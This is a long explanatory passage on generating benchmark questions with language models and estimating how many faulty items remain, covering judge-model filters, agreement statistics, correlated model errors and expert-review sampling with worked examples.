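A builder doesn't have to choose between a bare paragraph and a whole document. One cheap improvement is to add the headings above the passage, as Zhang and colleagues did. Another is to include the neighbouring passages, which Harris and colleagues used in their public health benchmark. A third is to write the item from one passage and then check it against the whole document. In the handbook example, they would probably work out as follows:

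| Method | What the generator or checker learns | Likely gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3 alone | One deadline | 60 days, for any grant |
| Section 3 with its heading | The deadline is for small grants | 60 days, for a small grant |
| Section 3 with section 4 | Large grants have another deadline | 60 days, for a small grant |
| Section 3, then a check against the whole handbook | There is an exception, and the deadline has changed | 45 days, for a small grant without fieldwork, or no item at all |

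Headings add only a few tokens and supply the kind of information that section 3 lacks, so there is little reason to leave them out. They help less if they contain only "Results" or "Section 3". Neighbouring passages can define a term or show that a distinction matters, but they rarely include material from an appendix.

If the generator can take more text, adding the text around the passage is probably better than adding similar passages from other documents. In the experiment by Levy, Mazor and colleagues, most models did better with more of the same articles in the extra space than with related paragraphs from elsewhere. Roig also found that accuracy on questions spanning several documents fell as the input grew.

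Checking against the whole document is the only one of these methods likely to find the exception and the correction. It also lets the generator work from a short passage, with few similar details to confuse, while the checker searches the document for anything that would change the answer. The checker will miss some problems in a long document, which leaves those items unchanged, and it may also reject some good questions. Neither mistake adds a wrong answer to the key if the checker can only reject items. A checker that can also rewrite them could introduce new errors.

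The check still covers only one document. It would not have found another study of the N1 test that reported a different recall, and it might not have found the Civil War answer about the Dahlonega coins. A builder could also have the checker search the whole collection, but the checker would then have to determine whether two passages about "Georgia" refer to the same place.

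## How much automatic checks remove

Most pipelines run automatic checks before anyone uses the items. Each check is a filter that rejects items that look faulty. A filter's *recall* is the share of faulty items that it rejects. Its *precision* is the share of its rejected items that are faulty.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, and a filter rejects 60 of the faulty items and 90 good ones.

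| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Kept | 40 | 810 | 850 |

The recall is 60% and the precision is 60 out of 150, or 40%. The *residual error rate*, the share of remaining items that are faulty, is 40 out of 850, or 4.7%. So this filter cuts the error rate by more than half, even though it misses 40% of the faulty items and most of the items it rejects are not faulty.

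If a share *e* of the items is faulty, the recall is *R* and the filter rejects a share *q* of all items, the residual error rate is

*e*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *q*).

Keeping the 90 good items that the filter threw away would hardly change the rate, which would be 40 out of 940, or 4.3%. To end up with 1,000 items, the builder would need to start with about 1,180. Replacing the lost items would be expensive if experts had written them, but a generator can do it cheaply, so Harris and colleagues tuned their filter for high recall and accepted lower precision.

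Heavy filtering could make the test easier, because a judge model is probably more likely to reject a good item if it is difficult or has a surprising answer.

### Requiring a quotation

One simple check makes the generator copy out the sentence that supports its answer, and software then looks for that sentence in the passage. This takes little compute and catches invented quotations. But in the access-log example, the generator could quote the manual's real sentence about "the standard retention period" and still give "90 days" as the gold answer. The item would pass even though the quoted sentence contains no number.

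The software also needs a rule for what counts as a match. According to *ResearchQA* (2026), exact matching fails when PDF extraction has garbled the text, while matching by similarity of meaning accepts fabricated quotations that are on topic. YourBench uses fuzzy string matching, which Shashidhar and colleagues describe as a test of grounding. It tolerates small differences in spelling and punctuation, but a changed digit is also a small difference, so numbers probably need a stricter rule.

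A real quotation often supports only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave real quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but a judge model found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

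When Opus 5's quotation didn't fully support its claim, the guideline usually did, but the model had quoted too little of it. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. In a benchmark pipeline, checking only that the quotation exists would therefore reject very few items from such a model, while requiring the quotation to support every detail would reject many good ones. The difference between the two checks may be smaller for benchmark items, since a gold answer is often just a phrase.

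### Answering the question again

Another check gives a model the question and the passage without the gold answer, and keeps the item only if the model's answer matches the gold one. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) used this method, and *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) applied it with GPT-4 as both generator and checker. The check also discards valid questions, so *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) proposes generating two questions for each answer.

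Having a model answer a question again can catch arithmetic errors and questions vague enough to produce different answers, but not errors caused by the passage. A model given only section 3 of the grant handbook will answer "60 days" every time, and one given garbled text that reads "106 cells" will answer "106".

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) used a version of this check on medical questions meant for training models. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote questions from clinical guidelines and then attempted each multiple-choice question up to eight times. The pipeline dropped a question if no attempt matched the official answer. It dropped 8.2% of the guideline questions and 8.4% of a set of questions with human-written answers. The share removed also depends on how hard the questions are for the answering model, so it is not an estimate of the generator's error rate.

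Allowing eight attempts also makes the check lenient. A model that guessed at random among four options would match a wrong key at least once in 90% of cases (1 − 0.75⁸). Real models tend to repeat their choice, so the check is stricter in practice, but it would be better to require a match on most attempts.

### Asking a judge model

A judge model can look for many kinds of fault at once. In *DKL* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models new knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B rated question-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed and reduced the two test sets from 425 pairs to 313 and from 2,269 to 1,554. The judge received only the question and the gold answer, so it could detect muddled questions more easily than answers that contradicted the book.

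*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) used GPT-5 Nano to filter generated benchmark questions. The model applied five tests to each question, such as whether the evidence gave one clear answer, and rejected any question that failed even one. To check the filter, eight researchers judged 120 rejected questions and 120 that had passed. They agreed with 61 of the rejections, a precision of 51%, and found 12 faulty questions among those that had passed.

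The filter rejected 61 of the 73 faulty questions in the sample, a reported recall of 84%. But this figure depends on rejected questions making up half the sample. If the filter rejects only one question in five in normal use, the same results imply a recall of about 56%, because far more questions pass and 10% of those are faulty. That 10% fault rate (95% confidence interval about 6% to 17%) is more useful than recall to someone building a benchmark. Cho and Lee emphasise a lower rate of missed faults, 4.2%, but it also covers an earlier filter and counts rejected items in the total. A later step picks the best of several passing questions, so the fault rate in the finished benchmark may be below 10%.

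Precision can also be misleading if most of the faults are easy to detect. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 98% precision for a judge that reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, the human-written mathematics test. The judge saw the official answer and several models' responses. About 30 questions were invalid, and 93.3% of those had grading problems, such as software that failed to recognise a correct response. Only about one had a wrong official answer, so the result is little evidence that the judge can find wrong answers.

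### How well judges match people

Researchers often measure agreement between a judge and a person with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results vary widely. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), on rating the accuracy of answers, the most human-like judges had kappas of 0.78 to 0.82 with people, and people averaged 0.80 with each other. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot for student policy questions, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.40 with people on whether the source supported a response, but only 0.14 on whether the response was correct, which it judged more generously than people did.

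The audit by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues is closer to the task of checking benchmark items. One clinician and two judge models from Google each reviewed the same 60 items from an earlier version of the team's training data. The table shows how many of the clinician's flags each judge also raised, with kappa in brackets. An item could have several faults.

| Fault | Flagged by the clinician | Also flagged by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Also flagged by Gemma-4-31B |
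|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 (0.23) | 3 (0.29) |
| Hallucination | 4 | 1 (0.20) | 1 (0.09) |
| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 (0.46) | 2 (0.35) |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 (0.52) | 3 (0.42) |

Both judges missed half of the factual errors and three of the four hallucinations. They also flagged items that the clinician did not. Gemini's kappa of 0.23 implies that it flagged about 12 items for factual errors, including roughly 9 that the clinician had not flagged. Some of those 9 could be real errors that the clinician missed, since nobody else reviewed the items.

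The judges did much better at finding bad items when they didn't have to name the fault. The clinician rejected 10 of the 60 items outright. A broader screen failed an item if the judge rated it negatively on any of five criteria. With Gemini as the judge, this screen caught 9 of the 10 bad items but also failed 17 of the 50 good ones. With Gemma, it caught 8 bad items and failed 11 good ones. A benchmark builder could reasonably accept losing those good items, because the share of bad items would fall from 17% to 3% with Gemini (1 of 34) and 5% with Gemma (2 of 41). The true figures could be quite different, though, because the audit had only ten bad items.

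### Giving the judge human-labelled examples

A judge can do better if it is first given other text about the same source, with human labels. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested this on the FaithBench summaries with a method called FaithJudge. To assess one of the ten summaries of a passage, the judge received the passage and the other nine summaries with their human labels.

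Judges were scored on *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries they caught and the share of consistent summaries they passed. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% with the labelled examples. The best result for any judge without them was 68.8%, on a set of passages chosen to be difficult.

Even with the examples, the judge missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. It also passed 50 of 84 summaries with benign hallucinations (unsupported but true), though these matter little in an answer key.

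FaithJudge needs human labels for every source, so it suits a builder who generates many items from a few long documents. If a builder generates one question for each of 5,000 passages, people would need to label extra items for all 5,000, and they might as well review the questions directly.

### Disagreement among readers and models

Benchmark builders can also have several people or models answer each question, then inspect the questions where their answers differ from the key. In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,335 multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of 91 cancer trials. About five crowdsourced readers answered each question with the form available, and their most popular answer matched GPT-4's on 97.9% of the questions.

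The researchers then examined 78 questions on which at least 60% of the readers rejected GPT-4's answer and no answer had more than half the votes.

| Cause of the disagreement | Questions |
|---|---|
| Readers' mistakes | 27 |
| Information missing from the consent form | 18 |
| More than one correct option | 10 |
| Wrong gold answer | 7 |
| Ambiguous terms | 13 |
| Form not in English | 3 |

Readers' mistakes account for 27 of the 78 problems, or 35%, which is less than the majority that Gao and colleagues attribute to human error. These mistakes are still the largest group, and nearly four times as common as wrong gold answers. A benchmark builder who automatically deleted every disputed question would lose some good ones, which is acceptable. Changing the answer key to the readers' most common answer would be worse, because it would introduce new errors.

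Four other language models also answered the 78 questions. They mostly disagreed with the answer key when the question was ambiguous, the form lacked the information or the key was wrong, so models might be able to do some of this checking. But the researchers did not inspect the other 1,257 questions by hand. Those would include any errors on which the readers agreed with GPT-4, so the recall is unknown.

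Some builders instead discard questions that models agree on. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025) describes a pipeline that drops a question as too easy when all the models choose the same option. This removed 70% to 85% of the generated questions. Like other ways of selecting the hardest questions, this filter tends to increase the share of wrong gold answers among those that remain. Human experts then answered every remaining question, which should have caught most of these errors, but a pipeline without that step would risk keeping them.

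### When the checker shares the generator's mistake

Agreement between a judge and a generator is weaker evidence if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a second judge also reviews the 100 faulty items in the opening example, and each judge misses 40 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

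*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each judge's miss rate. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 29.

The 0.56 correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A separate group of ten weaker judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The paper estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. This gives about 1.4 for the three stronger judges and 3.5 for the ten weaker ones. The stronger judges were far more accurate, though, so independence alone isn't a good reason for a builder to replace them with weaker ones. The correlations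 could also be different on benchmark items.

Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model from another company. This may be partly because the human graders followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention.

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Some of this overlap may come from errors in MMLU's answer key. If two models both give the right answer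 to a question whose key is wrong, the method counts that as a shared mistake, and this would affect the most accurate models most.

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using questions with no right answer. They told 13 models to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and to treat the concepts as real. One question was about which two particles take part in the nonexistent "Peterson interaction", and its gold answer was a neutrino and a neutron. The same 13 models then answered the questions, with the options shuffled.

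The models matched the invented answer key 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the generator first wrote a paragraph about the concept, the rate rose to 86%, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph. Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves and scored about 35% on those written without a paragraph and 55% on those written with one.

The models may have picked up clues in the wording rather than shared a belief in a neutrino and a neutron. For most generators, the correct option was the longest one in over half of the paragraph-based questions, though choosing the longest option would not be enough to reach 86%. Whatever the cause, a second model can confirm an invented answer without knowing the subject. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, could often recognise an invented paragraph when asked directly whether the concept was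 real, so benchmark builders should probably ask a checking model that question separately, before asking it to answer the item.

### Judges that can see the source

The models in that experiment had no text to consult, but a judge in a document-based pipeline usually has the passage, which should make it depend less on memory. In the PostgreSQL example, the judge may have memorized the same usual port as the generator, but it also has the manual, which lists a different one. The cardiology study supports this. The claims its checker disputed were wrong over twelve times as often as those it accepted, if differences between sources and guideline versions count as errors.

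Judges don't always follow the text they are given, though newer ones are much better at it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning before the verdict also seemed to help. Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell to 49.3% without reasoning, but only to 85.2% in the reasoning version. These judges compared short answers rather than reading passages, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but the problem is smaller for a builder using a current reasoning model than the GPT-4o result suggests.

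A judge can't use the passage to correct a mistake that the passage contains or causes, as in the handbook and Fort Necessity examples. For these errors, giving the judge extra text, such as the full handbook or a history of the war, matters more than choosing a judge from a different company.

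## Estimating the remaining errors by expert review

A filter's results don't show how many faulty items it missed. The direct way to find out is to have experts review a random sample of the finished items and use the share that they find faulty as an estimate for the whole benchmark. This estimate can be wrong because the sample happens to be unrepresentative or because the experts misjudge some items. A larger sample reduces only the first kind of error.

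### The PubHealthBench review

Harris and colleagues built PubHealthBench, a public health benchmark, at the UK Health Security Agency. They collected 1,150 current guidance documents from the British government's website and converted them to text. For the PDFs, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a vision model, an image of each page and the text that ordinary tools had extracted from it. Software then split the documents at their headings into 20,488 sections, and each section kept the headings above it.

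The researchers used a language model to discard sections with no public health recommendation, and dropped any section longer than about 2,000 words. For each of the remaining 7,946 sections, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote two multiple-choice questions, each with one gold answer and six distractors. The questions had to come from that section, but the prompt also included the adjacent sections as context and as material for distractors. The researchers instructed the model to write distractors that would challenge even a public health expert, but not to make any of them correct.

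This produced 15,666 usable questions. An older model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, checked them and rejected about 8%, which left 14,440. The researchers then removed questions about withdrawn guidance and balanced the number of questions from web pages and PDFs. The final benchmark has 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

Agency staff with experience in data science or public health reviewed a random sample of 800 questions. Two people separately judged the first 150, and the whole group discussed every disagreement so that everyone would apply the rules the same way. The reviewers then judged the other 650 individually. They rated each question good, acceptable or invalid. An acceptable question could lack some context or have a poorly phrased gold answer, as long as that answer was still the best option.

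Harris and colleagues estimate from this review that 5.5% of the benchmark, or 44 of the 800 questions, is ambiguous or invalid. Most of the 44 had a distractor as good as the gold answer. Each question has six distractors, so if each distractor had only a 0.5% chance of being as good as the gold answer, about 3% of the questions would have this fault, more than half of the 5.5%.

Fewer than 22 of the 44 had some other fault, so wrong gold answers affected less than 3% of the sample. This rate is fairly low, but the generator saw up to three sections with their headings, and the questions had already passed a filter.

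The count also depends on how reviewers treated ties, where a distractor is as good as the gold answer. Under the written rules, a question is acceptable if the gold answer is the best option and invalid if it is clearly worse than a distractor, so ties fit neither category. The reviewers evidently counted them as invalid, which seems right, but a more lenient group using the same rules could have reported less than half as many invalid questions.

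### An earlier trial, and what kappa measures

Before this review, Harris and colleagues had tested their filter on 150 questions from the earliest version of the pipeline. Two experts labelled each question as valid or as having one of four kinds of fault. They gave the same label to 81% of the questions (Cohen's kappa = 0.39).

Kappa measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

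κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Chance agreement is high when most items are valid. Two people who each flagged 20% of the items at random would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The experts in the trial agreed on 81%, but much of that agreement came from questions that nearly anyone would have passed. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 69%, so the experts achieved 12 of the 31 percentage points possible above chance.

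Harris and colleagues say that even experts found it hard to decide how much ambiguity a valid question may contain and how different a distractor has to be from the gold answer. A third expert joined the two reviewers to settle their disagreements. In the final labels, about 16% of the questions were faulty, and the filter would have reduced this to about 8%.

To do so, the filter had to flag 44% of the questions. These figures imply that it caught about 72% of the faulty questions and only about a quarter of the questions it flagged were faulty. The researchers caution that the sample was small.

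They then switched the generator from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3 and improved the prompt, and the share of questions the filter flagged fell from 44% to about 8%. This is a good sign, but the 8% is not an error rate. In the trial, the filter had wrongly flagged about 39% of the good questions. At that rate, it would have flagged far more than 8% of the new questions even if all of them had been good. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter worked on the final version.

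The published review covers only questions that the filter had passed, so the error rate before filtering is also uncertain. It could have been anywhere from about 5%, if all the rejected questions were good, to about 13%, if all were faulty. The estimate of 5.5% doesn't depend on the rejected questions because it comes from the finished benchmark.

### From a sample to the whole benchmark

Another random sample of 800 would probably have contained a slightly different number of invalid questions. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate about 95% of the time if someone drew many samples. Harris and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is

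[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share of faulty items in the sample, *n* is the number of items reviewed and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 44 faulty items in 800, *p* is 0.055 and the formula gives 5.7% ± 1.6%, or 4.1% to 7.3%, as published. The centre is a little above 5.5% because the method pulls every estimate slightly towards 50%. This matters most for small samples and very low rates, where the simpler formula *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) works badly.

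Extrapolating to all 8,090 questions gives an estimate of about 445 invalid questions, with a range of roughly 330 to 590. The review identified only 44 of them, so deleting those would probably leave about 400 among the questions that nobody had read.

The number of items reviewed largely determines how precise the estimate is. The table shows the interval for samples in which 5% of the items are faulty.

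| Items reviewed | Faulty items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 800 | 40 | 3.7% to 6.7% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items, and small audits give imprecise estimates. Majurski and Matuszek found 9 incorrect items out of 120, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 14%. The clinician who reviewed 60 MeditronFO items found factual errors in 10% of them, but the true rate could be 5% or 20%.

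The size of the benchmark hardly affects the precision of the estimate unless the sample is a large part of the benchmark. A sample of 800 from 80,000 questions would give almost as precise an estimate as 800 from 8,090. A rule such as "review 10% of the items" therefore gives a good estimate for a large benchmark and a poor one for a small benchmark.

A benchmark can contain faulty items even if reviewers find none in a sample. If 3% of the items were faulty, a random sample of 100 would still contain no faulty items about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. So a clean sample of 100 rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. In general, a clean sample of *n* items rules out rates above about 3/*n* at the same confidence. The simple formula above would wrongly give an interval of 0% to 0% for any clean sample.

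### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

A confidence interval treats every verdict as correct. In practice, reviewers miss some faults and also flag some good items. Their *sensitivity* is the share of faulty items that they flag, which is the same quantity as a filter's recall. Their *specificity* is the share of good items that they pass. The share of items they flag is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

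Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to the verdicts of judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The arithmetic is the same for human reviewers.

Nobody has measured the sensitivity and specificity of the PubHealthBench reviewers. The table shows two hypothetical groups of reviewers, each of which would flag 44 of 800 sampled questions.

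| | Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.98 | Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions in the sample | 36 | 61 |
| Faulty questions flagged | 29 | 37 |
| Good questions flagged | 15 | 7 |
| Total flagged | 44 | 44 |
| True rate | 4.5% | 7.6% |

So the same 5.5% could overstate or understate the true rate. In the right-hand column, the true rate is outside the published interval of 4.1% to 7.3%, even though the reviewers in that column wrongly flag only 1% of good questions.

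False alarms matter most when faults are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why for a different kind of labelling: even a small false-alarm rate applies to nearly all the items, while only the few faulty items can be missed. If 1% of a benchmark is faulty and reviewers wrongly flag 2% of the good items, most of the items they flag will be good. Discussing every flagged item as a group would remove many of these false alarms and take little time because there are few items to discuss, but it would not catch faults that every reviewer missed.

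The correction needs good values for sensitivity and specificity. A benchmark builder could estimate them by having a careful panel decide whether some of the items judged by the ordinary reviewers are faulty. Suppose the panel confirmed 50 faulty items, of which the reviewers had flagged 40, and 200 good items, of which they had flagged 4. This gives a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, so the corrected rate is 4.5%. But those values are estimates from small samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a method that takes this into account, and it gives an interval of about 1% to 8%. This is twice as wide as the published interval, mainly because 4 false alarms in 200 good items give only a rough estimate of specificity.

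Correcting a measured rate for a classifier's errors can give a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 0.968 to compare pairs of review comments. False alarms alone would make it flag 3.2% of the pairs. If it flagged fewer, the corrected rate would be negative, and the researchers would set it to zero.

The PubHealthBench filter is a more extreme example. Its results in the early trial imply a sensitivity of about 0.72 and a specificity of about 0.61. Using those values to correct the 8% that it flagged in the final version would give an estimated error rate of about −90%. The trial questions were too different from the final ones for these values to apply. The formula also divides by only 0.33 here, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor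 is small.

### What experts overlook

Reviewers also detect some kinds of fault much more often than others, which a single figure for sensitivity doesn't show. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, all ten scientists noticed cases where the model had misinterpreted their papers, even without a checklist. Only one noticed fabricated citation details, and that was by chance, because the scientist's own name was wrong.

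This shows that experts can be very good at finding one kind of error and very bad at finding another. It doesn't show that their sensitivity to fabricated citations was 10%, because the study didn't plant a known number of them. Reviewers presumably check the parts that interest them, which rarely include the page numbers in a reference. In a generated benchmark, they might similarly skim a date or a committee's name in the question on their way to the answer.

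Low sensitivity weakens the evidence from a clean sample. If reviewers catch only half of the faulty items, finding none in 100 allows a true rate of up to about 6%, not 3%. If they catch one in five, it allows up to about 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automatic judges of transaction agents, argues that a rate of zero from a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate until someone has measured the judge against independent human labels. The same applies to a human reviewer whose sensitivity is unknown.

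Builders could measure sensitivity by planting faults, such as a wrong number in a gold answer or a second correct option in place of a distractor, and counting how many the reviewers find. Planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones, so this would probably overestimate sensitivity somewhat, but it would still be better than assuming that reviewers catch everything.

### Random and targeted samples

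*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes reviews of random and targeted samples. The FLAME pipeline had produced 1,854 difficult multiple-choice problems from textbook chapters on machine learning and finance. For each problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out a chain of reasoning steps, then wrote a question that required them. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the result.

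One expert in each field solved sampled problems, compared their answers with the gold answers and examined the official reasoning. A random sample contained about 10% of each benchmark. A targeted sample came from problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered incorrectly, because wrong gold answers tend to be more common among problems that strong models fail.

| Benchmark | Wrong gold answers, random sample | Wrong gold answers, targeted sample |
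|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |

The researchers describe the error rate as significantly lower than MMLU's 6.5% and GSM8K's 5%. The machine learning data alone don't support this, because 3 errors in 100 problems are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.5%. The claim is better supported for the three benchmarks combined, whose random samples contained 3 errors in 202 problems, or 1.5%, with an interval of 0.5% to 4.3%. The MMLU figure also includes unclear questions, while the table counts only wrong gold answers. However, the FLAME experts found the questions clear.

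The two results of 0% come from small samples, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 4% for corporate finance (80 problems) and about 13% for personal finance (22 problems). The personal finance benchmark has at least one error, because the targeted sample contained one.

Targeting is the better use of experts' time if the aim is to repair the benchmark, because it usually finds more errors for the same effort. Suppose 40 of 1,000 items have wrong gold answers, and a strong model fails 36 of those and 144 of the others. One in five of the 180 failed items then has a wrong gold answer, so experts would find about 20 errors by reading 100 of them. In a random sample of 100 items, they would find about 4.

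But the 20% says nothing by itself about the whole benchmark. To get the overall rate, the builder also needs to know how many items the model failed and how many errors there are among the items it answered "correctly". In this example, 18% of the items are in the failed group and 82% are not, and 4 of those 820 are faulty, or about 0.5%. The overall rate is

0.18 × 20% + 0.82 × 0.5% ≈ 4%.

Experts can estimate both rates by reading a random sample from each group and weighting each group's results by its size. The FLAME researchers instead drew a separate random sample from the whole benchmark, which gives the overall rate directly.

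FLAME's targeted sample would also miss any mistake that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 shared, because the researchers used these two models to write and check the problems and then to pick out suspicious ones. A model that had no part in writing or checking the problems would be a better choice for that last step.

The three machine learning errors in the random sample each involved a constant or scaling factor that was missing or misapplied when the solution used a theorem. A builder could search the other 870 problems for this pattern and might repair several more with little effort.

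### Solving the question without the answer

The FLAME experts needed about 24 minutes per problem, or 118 hours for 290 problems. At that pace, one person working full time would need eight weeks (320 hours) to review 800 items. Generating all 1,854 problems cost about $515 in model fees.

Solving a problem before seeing the official answer keeps that answer from influencing the expert. A reviewer who already knows the official answer may look for reasons to accept it, especially if it comes with a fluent justification.

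*SPARK* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used a strict version of this approach. Its pipeline produced 234,000 science questions from research papers, for training models rather than testing them. In each of ten disciplines, two paid experts solved 30 questions without seeing the dataset's answers, then discussed any answers that differed. Their final answers matched the dataset's on 271 of the 300 questions (90.3%).

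The two experts agreed on 96% of the questions before any discussion, so careless mistakes by the experts probably explain only a few of the 29 mismatches. Most of the rest are likely to be errors in the dataset. The 95% interval for the mismatch rate is about 7% to 14%. The model that wrote SPARK's answers could not see the paper, and a judge model compared the answers with an outline of the paper afterwards. SPARK therefore isn't direct evidence about generators that answer from a passage.

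The sample also gave every discipline the same weight, although physics makes up 21% of the dataset and energy research less than 1%. This guarantees some coverage of small fields, but it makes the raw 90.3% only an approximate match rate for the whole dataset. If physics answers were much worse than energy answers, for example, the true rate would be lower.

Li and colleagues also ran an automatic version on 20,000 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each one, and a judge model compared its answer with the dataset's. The answers matched in 93.28% of cases, with a sampling error of only about 0.35 percentage points because the sample was so large. But this figure measures how often models agree, which is different from how often they are right, so the experts' 90.3% is more informative, though less precise.

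Solving questions blind works only if the solvers know the subject. Harris and colleagues had five staff members who were not trained public health specialists answer 600 PubHealthBench questions using a search engine, with a suggested limit of two minutes per question. They scored 88%, so about 72 answers differed from the key. A sample of that size should contain only about 33 invalid questions, so more than half of the mismatches must have been the test takers' own mistakes.

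An expert who answers a multiple-choice question with two equally good options may happen to choose the official one and not notice the fault. For a benchmark like PubHealthBench, where such ties were the most common fault, the reviewer should also explain why each of the other options is wrong.

### Checking the item against its passage

Reviewers work much faster when they see the item together with the text it came from. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) used this approach for an entire benchmark of 5,543 items. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had written each item from a single textbook paragraph. Medically trained annotators averaged about two minutes per judgement across the study's two experiments, roughly a twelfth of the time the FLAME experts took.

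They flagged 1,090 items, or 19.7%. Because they read every item, this figure has no sampling error as a description of the benchmark. The published interval of 18.6% to 20.7% is useful only for estimating the share of items that would be flagged if the same generator were given more paragraphs of the same kind.

This result counts against the argument that a short passage keeps errors rare. The generator was given one paragraph at a time, and the annotators still flagged nearly one item in five. PubHealthBench used a similar model with more context and had a rate of 5.5%, but the comparison isn't a fair test of context size. PubHealthBench had already been filtered for factual and other errors, while the automatic checks on the medical items covered only their structure. The medical study also counted inaccurate content, irrelevant content and content that didn't follow the instructions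 as hallucination.

The 19.7% combines items that annotators disputed because of a factual error with items on which they left feedback. Feedback was meant for more obvious hallucinations but may also have included milder complaints. Annotators disputed 461 items, or 8.3%. The rate was 26% for questions that asked for a list, 12% for multiple choice and 3% for short answers. A list has several entries, any of which can be wrong, so an average over all formats may be a poor estimate for a benchmark that uses only one.

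The consistency of the annotators is also unclear. About 45% of the items had a second annotator, and Colelough and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.92 for judgements of validity, but an average of only 0.23 for Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic that works with any number of raters. The two statistics should be nearly the same for yes-or-no judgements by two people, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers averaged the results over pairs of annotators. A kappa of 0.92 would mean that the second annotator nearly always flags the same items as the first, while 0.23 would mean that the second often passes items the first flagged. The raw count of 69 disagreements in 1,679 pairs is not enough to tell which figure is more accurate, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree on most items.

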